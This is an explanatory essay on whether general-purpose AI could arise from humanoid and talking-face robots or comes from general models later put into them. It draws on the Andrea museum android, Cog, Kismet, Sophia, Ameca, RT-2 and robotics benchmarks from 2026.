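# Can general-purpose AI come out of humanoid robots and talking-face systems?

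## What is being asked, and how these systems work

General-purpose capability is competence across many unrelated tasks, including tasks the system wasn't trained to do. The AI systems that have the most of it today descend from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Humanoid robots and talking on-screen characters come from a different line of work. Their builders want a machine that converses by voice while its face moves to match (a speech-and-face system), and some of them expect this work to produce results well beyond conversation. The question is whether building these systems could produce general-purpose AI, or whether it would have to be developed elsewhere and then added to them.

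In autumn 2023, an android called Andrea talked with visitors to the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany for six days. *Conversations with Andrea* (Heisler and Becker-Asano, 2025) describes interviews with 44 of those visitors. Nine had at first taken Andrea for a real person, and the average rating for usefulness was about seven out of ten. People asked it about cars, its age, its favourite food and arithmetic. It could answer such a range of questions because it used ChatGPT 3.5 over the internet. In a cluster of 334 replies, ChatGPT generated apologies and described itself as an AI language model, although it had been instructed to play an android. To improve the answers, the researchers later switched to ChatGPT 4.1 and supplied it with information about the exhibits. Their own findings were that computing the mouth movements was the slowest step and that visitors wanted more languages and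 quicker replies.

Whether the maker of such a robot has learned something usable in general AI depends on what it means to extract general capability from a specialised machine. It may mean reusing a method or component elsewhere, as a game studio would if it animated its characters with Andrea's lip-sync program. It may mean that data or training from the robot helps a general model do better on tests that have nothing to do with robots. Or it may mean that the robot itself develops general intelligence by seeing, talking and handling things.

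Reuse is ordinary engineering and easy to show. Showing that a general model improved takes a controlled experiment. Showing that intelligence grew inside the robot takes even more evidence, because most robots that seem clever start out with a language model, and researchers would have to account for what that model could already do. The museum study offers candidates for reuse, but no evidence that ChatGPT improved or that anything general developed in the android.

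### How a talking robot works

Most talking robots, including Andrea, run a chain of separate programs. A microphone records the visitor, and a speech recognition program turns the recording into text. A language model receives this text, the conversation so far and a description of the role it should play, and returns a written reply. A speech synthesis program turns the reply into audio, and another program works out from the audio how the mouth should move and sends commands to the motors in the face. Heisler and Becker-Asano logged median times of 0.97 seconds for recognition, 1.34 for ChatGPT, 0.91 for synthesis and 2.21 for the lips. That adds up to 5.43 seconds from the end of the question to the first spoken word, while people prefer to wait no more than one second.

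In Andrea, one program finds a nose in the camera image, and the neck turns to keep that nose in the centre, but the language model never receives an image.

Andrea's visitors held down a button while they spoke. Without a button, a robot has to detect when a person has finished. *ELLA* (2026) describes a home robot for young children's language learning. The robot waits up to ten seconds for the child to start, then ends the turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or after half a second if a detector classifies the sentence as complete. A robot also has to avoid transcribing its own voice. The humanoid in *PACE* (2026) pauses speech recognition while it talks.

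These systems usually choose a facial expression late in the process. In *PACE*, a small language model reads the finished sentence and infers an emotion, such as joy or confusion, and the robot blends a matching animation with the lip shapes. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the emotion from the language model's internal state as the model produces each word or piece of a word. It measures how far that state leans towards pleasant or unpleasant words, and towards calm or excited ones, then mixes seven preset expressions in proportion on a face with 29 motors. The face first moves after 0.96 seconds, compared with roughly 10 to 26 seconds for systems that wait to label the whole reply. The language model needed no further training because it already carried enough emotional information to drive a face, so in this case the robot benefited from the general system.

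An alternative to the chain is a speech language model, which takes in or produces spoken language as audio, with or without text along the way. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) describes a Pepper humanoid robot that runs on a single such model and can respond to a speaker's intonation, which a transcript omits. Many builders still use the chain. *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026), on a robot in a shopping mall, attributes this to the clearer control the chain gives over safety, the robot's role and its use of outside tools. *Conversation Coach* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that well-tuned chains can match the speed of direct speech models and still reason better. Researchers use the term "modality gap" for the drop in a model's score when the same question is spoken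 instead of written.

Whichever design they choose, builders can use an existing AI model for conversation. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026) automates the design of mechanical faces but uses Doubao, an existing voice model, for the talking. A good conversation with such a robot is therefore weak evidence about what its builders know of general AI.

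### From language model to robot controller

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. Andrea's language model had a body only in a minimal sense, since it received and produced only text. Giving a model control of an arm requires more, and the usual method builds on how language models handle text.

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, *Foundation Models in Robotics*, 2023). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. The procedure does not require the tokens to stand for text, and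 Firoozi and colleagues point out that images and robot actions can form sequences too.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. An encoder cuts each image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers in the same form as the lists that represent words, so the network can process both together. After training on images and text from the web, the model can caption a photograph or answer a question about it.

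A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model (VLM) that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on narrower data than the original training data, to output robot movements. A VLA is one kind of robot policy, which is a program or network that turns what a robot senses into what it does next.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes each robot movement with eight numbers: three to shift the hand, three to rotate it, one for the gripper and one to signal that the task is over. It divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 steps, so a movement becomes a short string of whole numbers that the network can write out like a sentence. Each training example consists of a camera image, a question asking what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and the string as the answer. In use, the robot makes the movement, and the system repeats the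 question with a new image, one to three times a second in the largest version.

RT-2 could use what it learned from web data when controlling a robot. For example, when asked for an improvised hammer, it could pick out a rock. It could apply movements from its robot data to new objects, but the web data did not teach it new movements. The robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months.

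Fine-tuning also overwrites some of what a model has learned. In one version of RT-2, the team took the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary and gave them new meanings as movement steps. Losing a few rare tokens matters little, but changes to the weights do more damage. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that let a model describe a picture so that they predict movements. If the training data contain only movements, nothing in training corrects the descriptions as they get worse. This loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, compare it to a tennis player whose backhand practice makes the coach harder to understand.

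Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *Bring Back Language to Actions*. PaliGemma, a small VLM, scored 53.8 per cent on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. π0-FAST and π0.5, two VLAs that other researchers had built from it, scored 9.9 and 8.2. Aissi and colleagues then took the difference between PaliGemma's and π0.5's weights, split it into components, and learned how much of each to keep. The blended model scored 48.7 on VQAv2 and completed about 90 per cent of a set of simulated handling tasks, close to π0.5's rate. Evidently π0.5 could have moved well without losing so much of its ability to answer questions about photographs. It may still have lost that ability permanently, since the blend draws on a saved copy of PaliGemma's weights.

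The common precaution is co-training, which means training on a mix of robot and general data. Brohan and colleagues did this with web data, and *Qwen-VLA* (2026) uses 3.4 per cent of its training tokens for general image-and-text material. Co-training is not a guarantee, since π0.5 was co-trained and still scored 8.2.

### Measuring what specialised training adds

Transfer is the effect of training in one domain on performance in another, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Roboticists often study cross-embodiment transfer, where skill learned with one body, robot or human, improves control of another. For general-purpose AI the interesting direction runs outward, from robots, speech and faces to general tests:

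*transfer = general-test score with the specialised training − general-test score of a matched model without it*

The two models must start from the same point, use the same method and use the same amount of compute (calculation during training). *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) provides the form of the measure. It subtracts an algorithm's expected error without the extra data from its expected error with the data, so in its version a positive number means harm. The paper requires the same algorithm in both cases because otherwise the difference may come from the algorithm rather than the data. Equal compute is an additional requirement, so that a model doesn't look better only because it trained for longer.

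An invented example shows why the matched model matters. Suppose a VLM scores 60 on a general exam. A company trains it further on a mixture of half robot recordings and half general questions with answers, and the new model scores 64. The company may well credit the robot recordings for the 4-point gain. Someone then trains the original VLM with the same compute on general questions alone, and that model scores 67. Transfer from the robot recordings is therefore 64 − 67, or −3 points.

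The recordings may still be useful. Suppose another model, trained only on the general half of the mixture, scored 63. The recordings then added one point, while the same compute used on more general questions would have added four. A laboratory with plenty of good general data would leave the recordings out, but one that had run out might want the extra point. It therefore helps to know how the matched model's training used the compute saved by leaving out the recordings.

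Published results often compare the newly trained model only with the original. In *Embodied-R1.5*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, on more than 15 billion tokens of material about planning, pointing and spatial reasoning for robots. On seven general vision tests, the new model lost little compared with the original, and it improved on two, MMMU (university-level questions with images) and ScienceQA (science questions). But the team had also mixed in a substantial amount of general visual, logical and instruction-following data to prevent forgetting. The comparison is good evidence that the model kept its general abilities, but it doesn't show whether the robot material raised those two scores, because the general material may have raised them instead.

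### What "self-thinking" can mean

At the CES trade show in 2026, two humanoids from Realbotix talked to each other for over two hours without a script. According to Tomorrow's World Today's *Two Humanoid Robots Chat For Hours Without a Script*, the robots were "doing the thinking themselves", which in context means that the software ran on the robots rather than on a distant server. The company's chief executive also said that they "knowingly" conversed. Where a program runs has no bearing on whether it knows anything, but talk of self-thinking robots mixes up several separate claims like these.

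The most modest claim is that a robot works without teleoperation, which is remote control by a person. Researchers have used teleoperation with other androids in public. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense, and so was Andrea.

A stronger claim is that the robot sets its own sub-goals, and some robots now do. Stulp and colleagues describe how π0.5 generates intermediate steps such as "pick up the pillow" when told to "clean the bedroom". Yuan and colleagues' model breaks the task of making milk tea into steps, finds the parts it needs to touch, and checks its own progress. When it failed to press the switch on the tea dispenser, it tried again and succeeded. In both cases, a person had chosen the overall goal.

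A robot's fluent talk about itself is poor evidence for the strongest claim, that the robot understands its own existence. Andrea's largest cluster of replies, over 1,100, was about being a robot or android, but in other replies the same system said it was a language model. Instructions and training text are enough to explain both kinds of reply.

Researchers disagree about where general ability comes from, partly because they disagree about grounding, the connection between a system's symbols or words and the things they refer to. Some hold that a machine gains both grounding and general intelligence by having a body, a face and a voice, such as those of Hanson Robotics' Sophia. Others hold that general ability arises without a body, in models trained on text and images, and that engineers then put it into robots such as Ameca, from the British firm Engineered Arts. A third view, compatible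 with either, is that nobody can reliably predict when robots will think and act for themselves.

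## The case that a body, a face and a voice lead to general intelligence

People who expect general intelligence to come out of social robots usually start from how children learn. "A child doesn't learn by sitting in a black box," said Brian Scassellati, then a graduate student at MIT, in MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*. A child picks things up and drops them, while adults nearby point, name things and correct mistakes. If human intelligence is general because it develops this way, a machine with a body, a face and a voice might develop general intelligence the same way, while a machine that only reads never would.

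The argument has four premises:

1. Words get their meaning from contact with the things they refer to. A system that has handled nothing but text can use words without understanding them.
2. Acting reveals cause and effect. By watching or reading, a system can learn that two events go together, but to find out whether one brings about the other it has to intervene and see what changes.
3. People will teach whatever they can talk to face to face. A robot with a readable face and a voice therefore gets lessons that nobody has to program.
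4. New skills build on old ones, so a robot that learns like this will go on to learn things its builders never planned.

If all four hold, a social robot can become generally capable, given enough time and company.

Different researchers supplied different parts of this argument. The claims about meaning and causes apply to any kind of body, even a faceless robot arm bolted to a bench. The face and voice matter only for teaching. The claim that the resulting intelligence would be general depends entirely on skills continuing to build on one another, which is a prediction that needs evidence from robots.

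### Turing's child machine, Cog and Kismet

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause. Rewards and punishments alone would carry too little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving the machine orders.

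At the end of the paper, Turing suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess, or by buying the machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

Turing did not think the child machine needed a complete human body, though. It would have no legs and might have no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication. But Keller learned through touch, so her example shows that a mind can do without particular senses and leaves open whether it can do without a body.

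In 1993 Rodney Brooks and colleagues at MIT began building Cog, a humanoid torso with arms, a neck and moving eyes, which was close to the second option. An early MIT News report called it a serious attempt at a robot with "something approaching general purpose cognitive abilities". In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998), Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues attributed human intelligence to gradual development, social interaction, a body coupled to the world, and the combining of the senses. They thought AI researchers had wrongly set all of these aside as complications. They made the strong claim that building human-like intelligence requires human-like interaction with the world. They also argued, more practically, that a real body is easier to work with than a simulation, which has to compute gravity and friction.

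Cog demonstrated the practical claim in several ways. The robot first learned which eye movement would bring a point in its view to the centre. It then reused that map when learning to reach, so it didn't have to learn reaching from scratch. Cog also used vision to train its hearing. When something moved and made a noise, the robot used the position it saw to correct its estimate of where the sound came from. To control the arms, the team gave each joint its own oscillator, a small program that produces a rhythm and adjusts it to the forces at that joint. The software didn't link the two arms, but when Cog held a slinky toy between its hands, the pull of the spring brought the arms into step. Without the toy, they moved out of step.

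By 1998 Cog could centre its eyes on a target, reach, turn towards sounds, find faces and copy a nod. These are all skills of perception and movement, and infants develop most of them in about their first year. Reusing the eye map did let one skill help another, but the two skills are closely related. Scassellati told MIT News that it wasn't clear what other tasks would become easier now that Cog could reach. Work on the robot had stopped by 2003, and its main legacy was in the study of how people and robots interact.

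Cynthia Breazeal, a member of the Cog team, took up the social part of the argument with Kismet, a robotic head with large blue eyes, lips, ears and eyebrows. She chose features known to make adults want to look after a baby. "Can we build a much more open-ended learning system?" she asked in MIT News' *MIT team building social robot*. She answered that people already have a social system for helping one another learn. A robot that could use it might not need its builders to program all its behaviour.

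People reacted to Kismet's expressions. When an object came too close for its cameras, the robot drew its head back, and the person in front of it usually took the hint and stepped back too, which increased the distance further. Kismet also classified tone of voice and replied in babble. According to slides from MIT, it used average pitch and the variation in the voice's energy to help separate scolding, praise and soothing.

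Kismet's social behavior worked well enough that visitors told Breazeal they found it jarring when she switched the robot off. But Discover (1998) reported that Kismet wasn't really learning yet, and in the later MIT News interview Breazeal still spoke of moving on to other forms of learning once its social skills were good enough. Slides by Breazeal describe a later study at MIT's Media Lab in which 18 people, given no instruction in how to teach, each taught a robot two tasks that had a hidden rule. The robot learned the rule in 33 of the 36 sessions. So untrained people can teach a robot, at least when its designers have already fixed the task and the kind of rule it has to find. The study doesn't show whether such lessons add up to general ability, and Kismet didn't get far enough to test that.

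### Sophia

Sophia, which Hanson Robotics made in Hong Kong, is the best-known robot built with this hope. Ben Goertzel, the company's chief scientist for several years, is a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general-purpose capability at a human level. He recalls in AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI (Ben Goertzel)* that the company's founder, David Hanson, wanted machines that would love people, and thought the way to get them was to build one that could look people in the eye. Goertzel was more interested in algorithms, but he came to see the robots as a way to bring up an early AGI. It would work beside people as a home helper, a teaching assistant or a nurse, and learn their values along with the facts, much as children learn kindness by doing kind things with their parents.

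Sophia's actual software was more modest. In a 2018 account, Goertzel listed three systems that the company had used to run the robot:

- A "timeline editor" played back speeches that people had written in advance.
- A chatbot chose replies from a large stock of templates according to the context, sometimes adding text from the internet.
- OpenCog, a program that Goertzel had helped design with AGI in mind, was to reason and learn.

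Most of Sophia's public appearances used the script or the chatbot. Quartz reported in 2017 that the lines Sophia delivered on the *Tonight Show* and at the United Nations came from people, although the software might choose when to say them. When the team used Sophia for research, the robot had no prepared jokes and answered simple questions, such as whether a door was open or shut.

OpenCog was meant to replace the stock of replies with a single system that connected what the robot saw, said and did. Its reasoning part, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws conclusions from uncertain statements. Goertzel planned to add a model of emotion that would affect the robot's thinking, and to have the system generate language from grammar it had worked out itself. In a 2016 demonstration, a sister robot called Han used OpenCog to reason through some syllogisms. Goertzel described the logic as trivial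 and said the demonstration was mainly a test of whether the parts would work together. The team could not run OpenCog as a stable real-time controller for the robots until 2018, after years of effort.

The Loving AI project ran a pilot study in Hong Kong in which the robot Sophia led ten people, one at a time, through 10 to 15 minutes of conversation and meditation (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, *Loving AI*, 2017). On average, participants reported more loving feelings and a better mood on questionnaires after the session than before it, and heart monitors showed that their heart rates fell. The study had no comparison group, so sitting quietly with a recording for 15 minutes might have had the same effect, and the team called the results "preliminary and inconclusive".

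Even a strong result would have shown only an effect on people, since the study didn't test whether the robot had learned anything. The 2017 paper credits both OpenCog and ChatScript, a tool for writing scripted dialogue, but in the 2018 account Goertzel said that a relatively simple chatbot script had run the pilot. The team used OpenCog in the next round of trials, though Goertzel admitted that they didn't use it in a sophisticated way. One episode shows how little the effect depended on intelligence. During a session, the software stalled for eight minutes. The participant sat with closed eyes, and Sophia closed its eyes too, because the team had programmed it the night before to copy people's blinks. The participant later described the experience as transcendent, and the engineer who led the technical work suspected that the fault had helped.

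In The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), Goertzel said it was "not ideal" that people believed Sophia had AGI. But he thought it was worse to believe AGI would never arrive than to believe it already had, and he pointed out that publicity is useful to a start-up. Hanson went further, agreeing on television when a host asked if Sophia was basically alive. Business Insider reported that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the robot "Potemkin AI". Goertzel replied that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human intelligence.

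Goertzel told the podcast that audiences credited Sophia with more awareness than it had, even right after someone had explained on stage how it worked. With an earlier robot, a likeness of the novelist Philip K. Dick, a colleague typed the replies from another room. Some visitors still felt they had been talking to Dick after the team showed them the colleague at the keyboard. Goertzel himself couldn't always tell within three or four minutes which of Sophia's three systems was running. A face and a voice evidently make people want to engage, as the argument requires, but they also make a short conversation nearly useless as a test of what the machine understands.

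Goertzel's remark about design damages the argument most. He said a robot project aimed at AGI should build a "robo toddler" that learned words for what it was seeing, so that its language rested on its experience. Sophia had to chat about sport, the weather or whatever conference it was attending, most of which it had no experience of. The need to sound fluent pushed the team towards scripts and away from general intelligence. Anyone building a robot for conversation faces the same pressure, because customers expect it to talk like an adult from the first day. Language models have since replaced the scripts, but they don't supply the missing experience.

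### Recent arguments for embodiment

Since language models became good at conversation, the case for embodiment has focused on what they lack. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a sentence is one interpretation of reality and leaves most of it out. "Pork belly can be eaten" is true only if someone has cooked it, nobody at the table has a religious objection, and too many other conditions to list are met. A system can give reasons for judging a banana ripe enough to eat, but those reasons ultimately rest on people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. Planning has the same problem, since whether a route through a building is feasible depends on the robot's height and the load the floor will bear.

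The banana example is weaker than it looks. People did have to eat the bananas, but they also wrote about it, and a model can learn from what they wrote. The written record is always partial, as Tan and Jaiswal would say, but that doesn't show that general intelligence needs what is missing.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, because no agreed test for AGI exists, experts will have to judge whether it has been achieved. They expect most experts not to be convinced until an AI has run a robot successfully in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. Part of their case is dated because it relied on the invented facts and poor common sense of 2023's language models. AI systems without bodies have since proved major open theorems, but Tan and Jaiswal had already said that excelling at intellectual tasks wouldn't settle whether a system is AGI. Their prediction about what will persuade people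 could be right even if general intelligence doesn't require a body.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, emphasize learning through action. A language model trains on a fixed collection of text and then changes little. In their view, it learns which things occur together but not what causes what, and it is not affected by whether its statements are true. An embodied agent would keep learning from the results of its own actions. It would also save its builders the work of matching data from different senses, because a robot that sees, hears and moves at once collects that data already paired. Paolo and colleagues would keep language models as one component, comparable to a newborn's inborn tendencies.

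In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a June 2025 essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel argues against the idea that joining text, images and other kinds of data in one large modular network will produce general intelligence. He expects that approach to fail in the near term at reasoning about movement and at social coordination. He would start from interaction with an environment and let the separate handling of sight or language emerge from it. His argument supports embodiment but not the way most talking robots are built, since the programs in a robot like Andrea are even more loosely connected than the networks he criticises.

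In April 2026 a team led by Akila Kadambi at the University of Southern California made a different case in the journal *Neuron*. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, reports their example of a few moving dots that trace a person walking. People see the walker at once, while AI systems may take the dots for a constellation. Kadambi thinks this happens because AI doesn't experience the world and so doesn't understand it. The team is especially interested in the body's internal signals, such as those that keep an animal's condition stable and make risks matter to it. They think an AI with something similar would be safer, because it would have a reason to hold back or ask when it was unsure. The example shows a weakness in current systems, but a body may not be the only fix, since training on more films of moving people might also work.

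OpenAI has also returned to robotics, about four years after closing its first programme, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics*, gives the team's purpose as general-purpose robotics and "pushing towards AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world settings". This could mean that robots will help to produce AGI, or only that OpenAI wants its AI to work in the physical world as well. Another OpenAI advertisement favours the second reading, because in it the general model comes before the robot. It describes the mission as expanding the company's foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to support robots, with abilities that include communication "through voice and emotions".

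These positions differ in how strong a claim they make, and also in what they accept as a body:

| Source | Is embodiment necessary or a help? | What counts as embodiment |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | Necessary for human-like intelligence, and a help to the engineer | A physical robot, preferably humanoid |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Necessary for AGI, and for convincing people of it | Sensing and acting in a physical or virtual environment; the convincing demonstration must be physical |
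| Paolo and colleagues | Necessary for true understanding | Any agent that senses, changes and learns from its surroundings, even a network router |
| The Gradient | Primary, and the place to start | Interaction with an environment |
| McNulty, on Kadambi's team | Necessary for human-like reasoning about space, action and people | Internal states that regulate behaviour, with no need to copy human biology |
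| OpenAI | No claim that it is necessary | Robots of many shapes |

Only Brooks and colleagues call for anything like a humanoid, and none of the more recent authors says general intelligence requires a face. A router that adjusts itself to network traffic is very different from a humanoid robot like Sophia. Any argument from these papers to a talking humanoid still has to rely on the claim about teaching, and the best support for that claim remains Breazeal's work with robots that learned fairly small things.

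The answer also depends on what AGI means. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two common tests. One is whether an AI could replace a remote worker, which takes no body. The other, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is whether a machine could make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The essay adopts the standard of matching people in every respect, and by that standard an AGI obviously has to handle physical objects. But it might gain that ability last, after its intelligence had developed in some other way.

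### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree that intelligence needs grounding, but deny that grounding has to come through a body. They define embodiment as presence in the physical world, and intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They chose these four properties by comparing five established definitions, and then ask whether a program without a body could have each one.

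Prediction is the easiest case, and in their view it doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics alone. Motivation needs some way to rank one state of affairs above another. That ranking has to come from outside the symbols, but it can come from people's ratings of a model's answers, which companies already use to train chatbots. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe the result, which it can do by running code or using a website. Learning from experience needs a ranking of outcomes and a consistent environment in which to try things. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both, and became better than any human player without using a physical board.

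Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model, running on a server, that must earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It can browse the internet, write its own tools and keep notes in files. A cooperative person moves the money and passes the checks that keep bots off websites, but contributes no ideas. The model might sell code fixes, see which jobs pay best and do more of those. This thought experiment proves nothing by itself, although language-model agents now do long stretches of work with much the same equipment.

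They expect AI to arise first through embodiment because the physical world is so much richer than any digital one, and they concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, the feel for how objects fall, slide and break. But they don't think intelligence requires physical intuition. Anyone who thinks it does will reject their definition, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

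Some of the disagreement is over definitions. Paolo and colleagues count an agent as embodied if it senses, acts on and learns from its surroundings, and they say that a personal assistant built on a language model could one day be embodied "within a symbolic realm". Ma and Narayanan's money-earning agent would come close to qualifying. They all agree that a system has to act and get feedback, and that reading alone isn't enough. They differ mainly on whether to call the result a body. A software agent can therefore meet much of what the claims about meaning and causes require, so those claims support humanoid robots less than they first appear to.

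A study of word learning bears on the separate question of whether a system has to act at all. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on video and speech recorded by a camera on one young child's head. The network learned to connect words with the things they name, a modest form of grounding, although it never moved or touched anything.

Defenders of embodiment can counter with an older experiment. In 1963 Held and Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten in each pair could move and so controlled the carousel, while the other rode along and got the same views. Only the kitten that moved for itself developed normal vision. Paolo and colleagues use the result as evidence that seeing is not enough. The experiment is good evidence about kittens, but a neural network isn't a growing animal, and Vong and colleagues' network did learn from views it hadn't chosen.

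A better reply is that the network, though it never acted itself, learned from video of a child who did. The child chose where to look, walked up to things and handled them, and the adults talked about whatever had the child's attention. Naming objects is also very different from predicting what will happen when they are pushed, which is where the embodiment side says action matters most. Still, if a network can learn part of what it needs from recordings of a person's actions, a company could put cameras on people, which is cheaper than raising a robot child.

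## The case that general ability arises without a body and is then put into robots

The opposing view is that general ability develops in models trained on text, images and code, and that a robot becomes capable when engineers connect it to one of these models. The robot's builders supply only the body, and perhaps a face and some social behavior. If this is right, progress in androids will mostly follow progress in general models and contribute little to it. The best evidence is that robots have gained abilities when a general model improved, in some cases without any change to the robot.

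### Ameca

In July 2023, nine robots took questions from reporters at a United Nations conference on AI in Geneva. One was Ameca, a humanoid made by Engineered Arts. A reporter asked whether it intended to rebel against its creator, Will Jackson, who was sitting beside it. Ameca's eyes rolled to one side, then it answered that Jackson had been nothing but kind. Some people who saw a clip of the exchange thought the robot looked exasperated.

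Taylor (2023), in *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*, reports Jackson's explanation of the apparent side-eye. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, produced the answers and took about two seconds over each. Engineered Arts had programmed Ameca to look up and to the left during the wait, as people often do while thinking, so that nobody would assume it had frozen. In Geneva the robot sat low, so it was still making eye contact when it looked up, and the look came across as side-eye.

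Jackson told Taylor that he knew of no occasion when GPT-3 had shown "the slightest hint of agency or sentience". In Inquirer Technology's *The world's most advanced robot, Ameca, sees a bright future* (2023), he said the robot had "the memory of a goldfish". Ameca's language model was trained on text written by people, and when Jackson asked about the scariest moment of its life, the robot described seeing a ghost in its bedroom as a child.

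He also said that two and a half years earlier he would have guessed that conversation of this quality was five years away. It arrived sooner because other companies had trained models on text. "Currently, it's the worst-ever party guest," he says of Ameca in The Economist's *Humanoid robots are getting close to reality*, because it interrupted every conversation and never stopped talking. His own firm, Engineered Arts, was working on that different problem by training its robots to recognise faces and judge who was paying attention. Those skills would be useful in any machine that talks to a group, but GPT-3 could converse without them.

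Robot makers usually gain by exaggerating what their machines can do, so Jackson's modest account is fairly credible. But his remarks are about the Ameca of 2023 and don't rule out that a robot with a lasting memory could learn more.

### Web knowledge in a robot arm

Ameca's language model determined what the robot said, but it took longer to get such a model to direct a robot's actions. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* begins its account in April 2022 with SayCan, a Google system in which a language model broke a job into steps. For cleaning up a spill, the first step was to fetch a rag, and the model's general knowledge ruled out using a placemat instead. But the model couldn't move the robot's arm, so separate software had to carry out each step.

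RT-2, which outputs movements as strings of numbers, removed that division in 2023. Brohan and colleagues compared it with earlier systems trained on the same robot data in about 6,000 trials. RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, Google's previous model, on familiar tasks, but succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems with new objects, backgrounds and rooms. The difference was biggest on tasks that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the numeral 3, taking a can to the person with glasses, or following an instruction in Spanish. The best version of RT-2 succeeded at these more than three times as often as RT-1.

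RT-2 also had up to 55 billion parameters (adjustable weights) against RT-1's 35 million, so size alone might have explained the gains. To check this, the team trained a version with 5 billion parameters from scratch, without any of the earlier training on web images and text, and it performed very poorly. Mathematical ability also carried over from a general model to the robot. One version of RT-2 was built on PaLM-E, a general model whose training had made it better at mathematics, and that version did better on robot tasks involving sums than a larger version built on a more visual model.

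All of RT-2's movements still came from the robot recordings, and Brohan and colleagues think those recordings didn't contain enough different skills. General knowledge helped the robot only to decide which object to move and where to put it.

For a few years after RT-2, better general models did not automatically mean better robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* explains that existing vision-language models were already good enough at parsing commands and identifying objects, so a more capable one didn't remove the bottleneck. The VLAs in wide use are also small. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, while Understanding Robots cites estimates in the trillions for the largest general models.

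Until recently, language models were weak even at planning what a robot should do. *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*, by Jacobs, describes Butter-Bench, a test in which Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum and gave them office tasks such as finding and delivering butter. The robot controlled its own motors and accepted broad commands such as "rotate" or "go to these coordinates". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people using the same controls completed 95 per cent. Because the robot handled the movement, the models' shortfall must have come largely from spatial reasoning and decisions.

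### Direct control in 2026

In July 2026 general models were still bad at controlling a robot arm directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models used camera images to direct each movement of the gripper. Success rates ranged from zero to 5.5 per cent. MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, scored 86 per cent on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots.

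OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In a test by Robocurve, an independent evaluator, Astra used a robot arm to place a block in a bowl and succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded 5 per cent of the time. An OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap arm and some brushes, and after five attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built specially for robots.

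Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The strongest specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A couple more precision tasks in the benchmark could have put a different model in the lead.

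Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 64.9 per cent of RoboDojo, well above many specialist models. The result came out on the opening day of the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that speakers and students there were already making dark jokes about Astra putting them out of work. The same week, news came out that OpenAI had dissolved its robotics team. The company had advertised for people to help it push towards AGI in physical settings, but its biggest advance in robotics had come from a general model. Companies close teams for many reasons, so the closure is only weak evidence about where OpenAI expects progress to come from.

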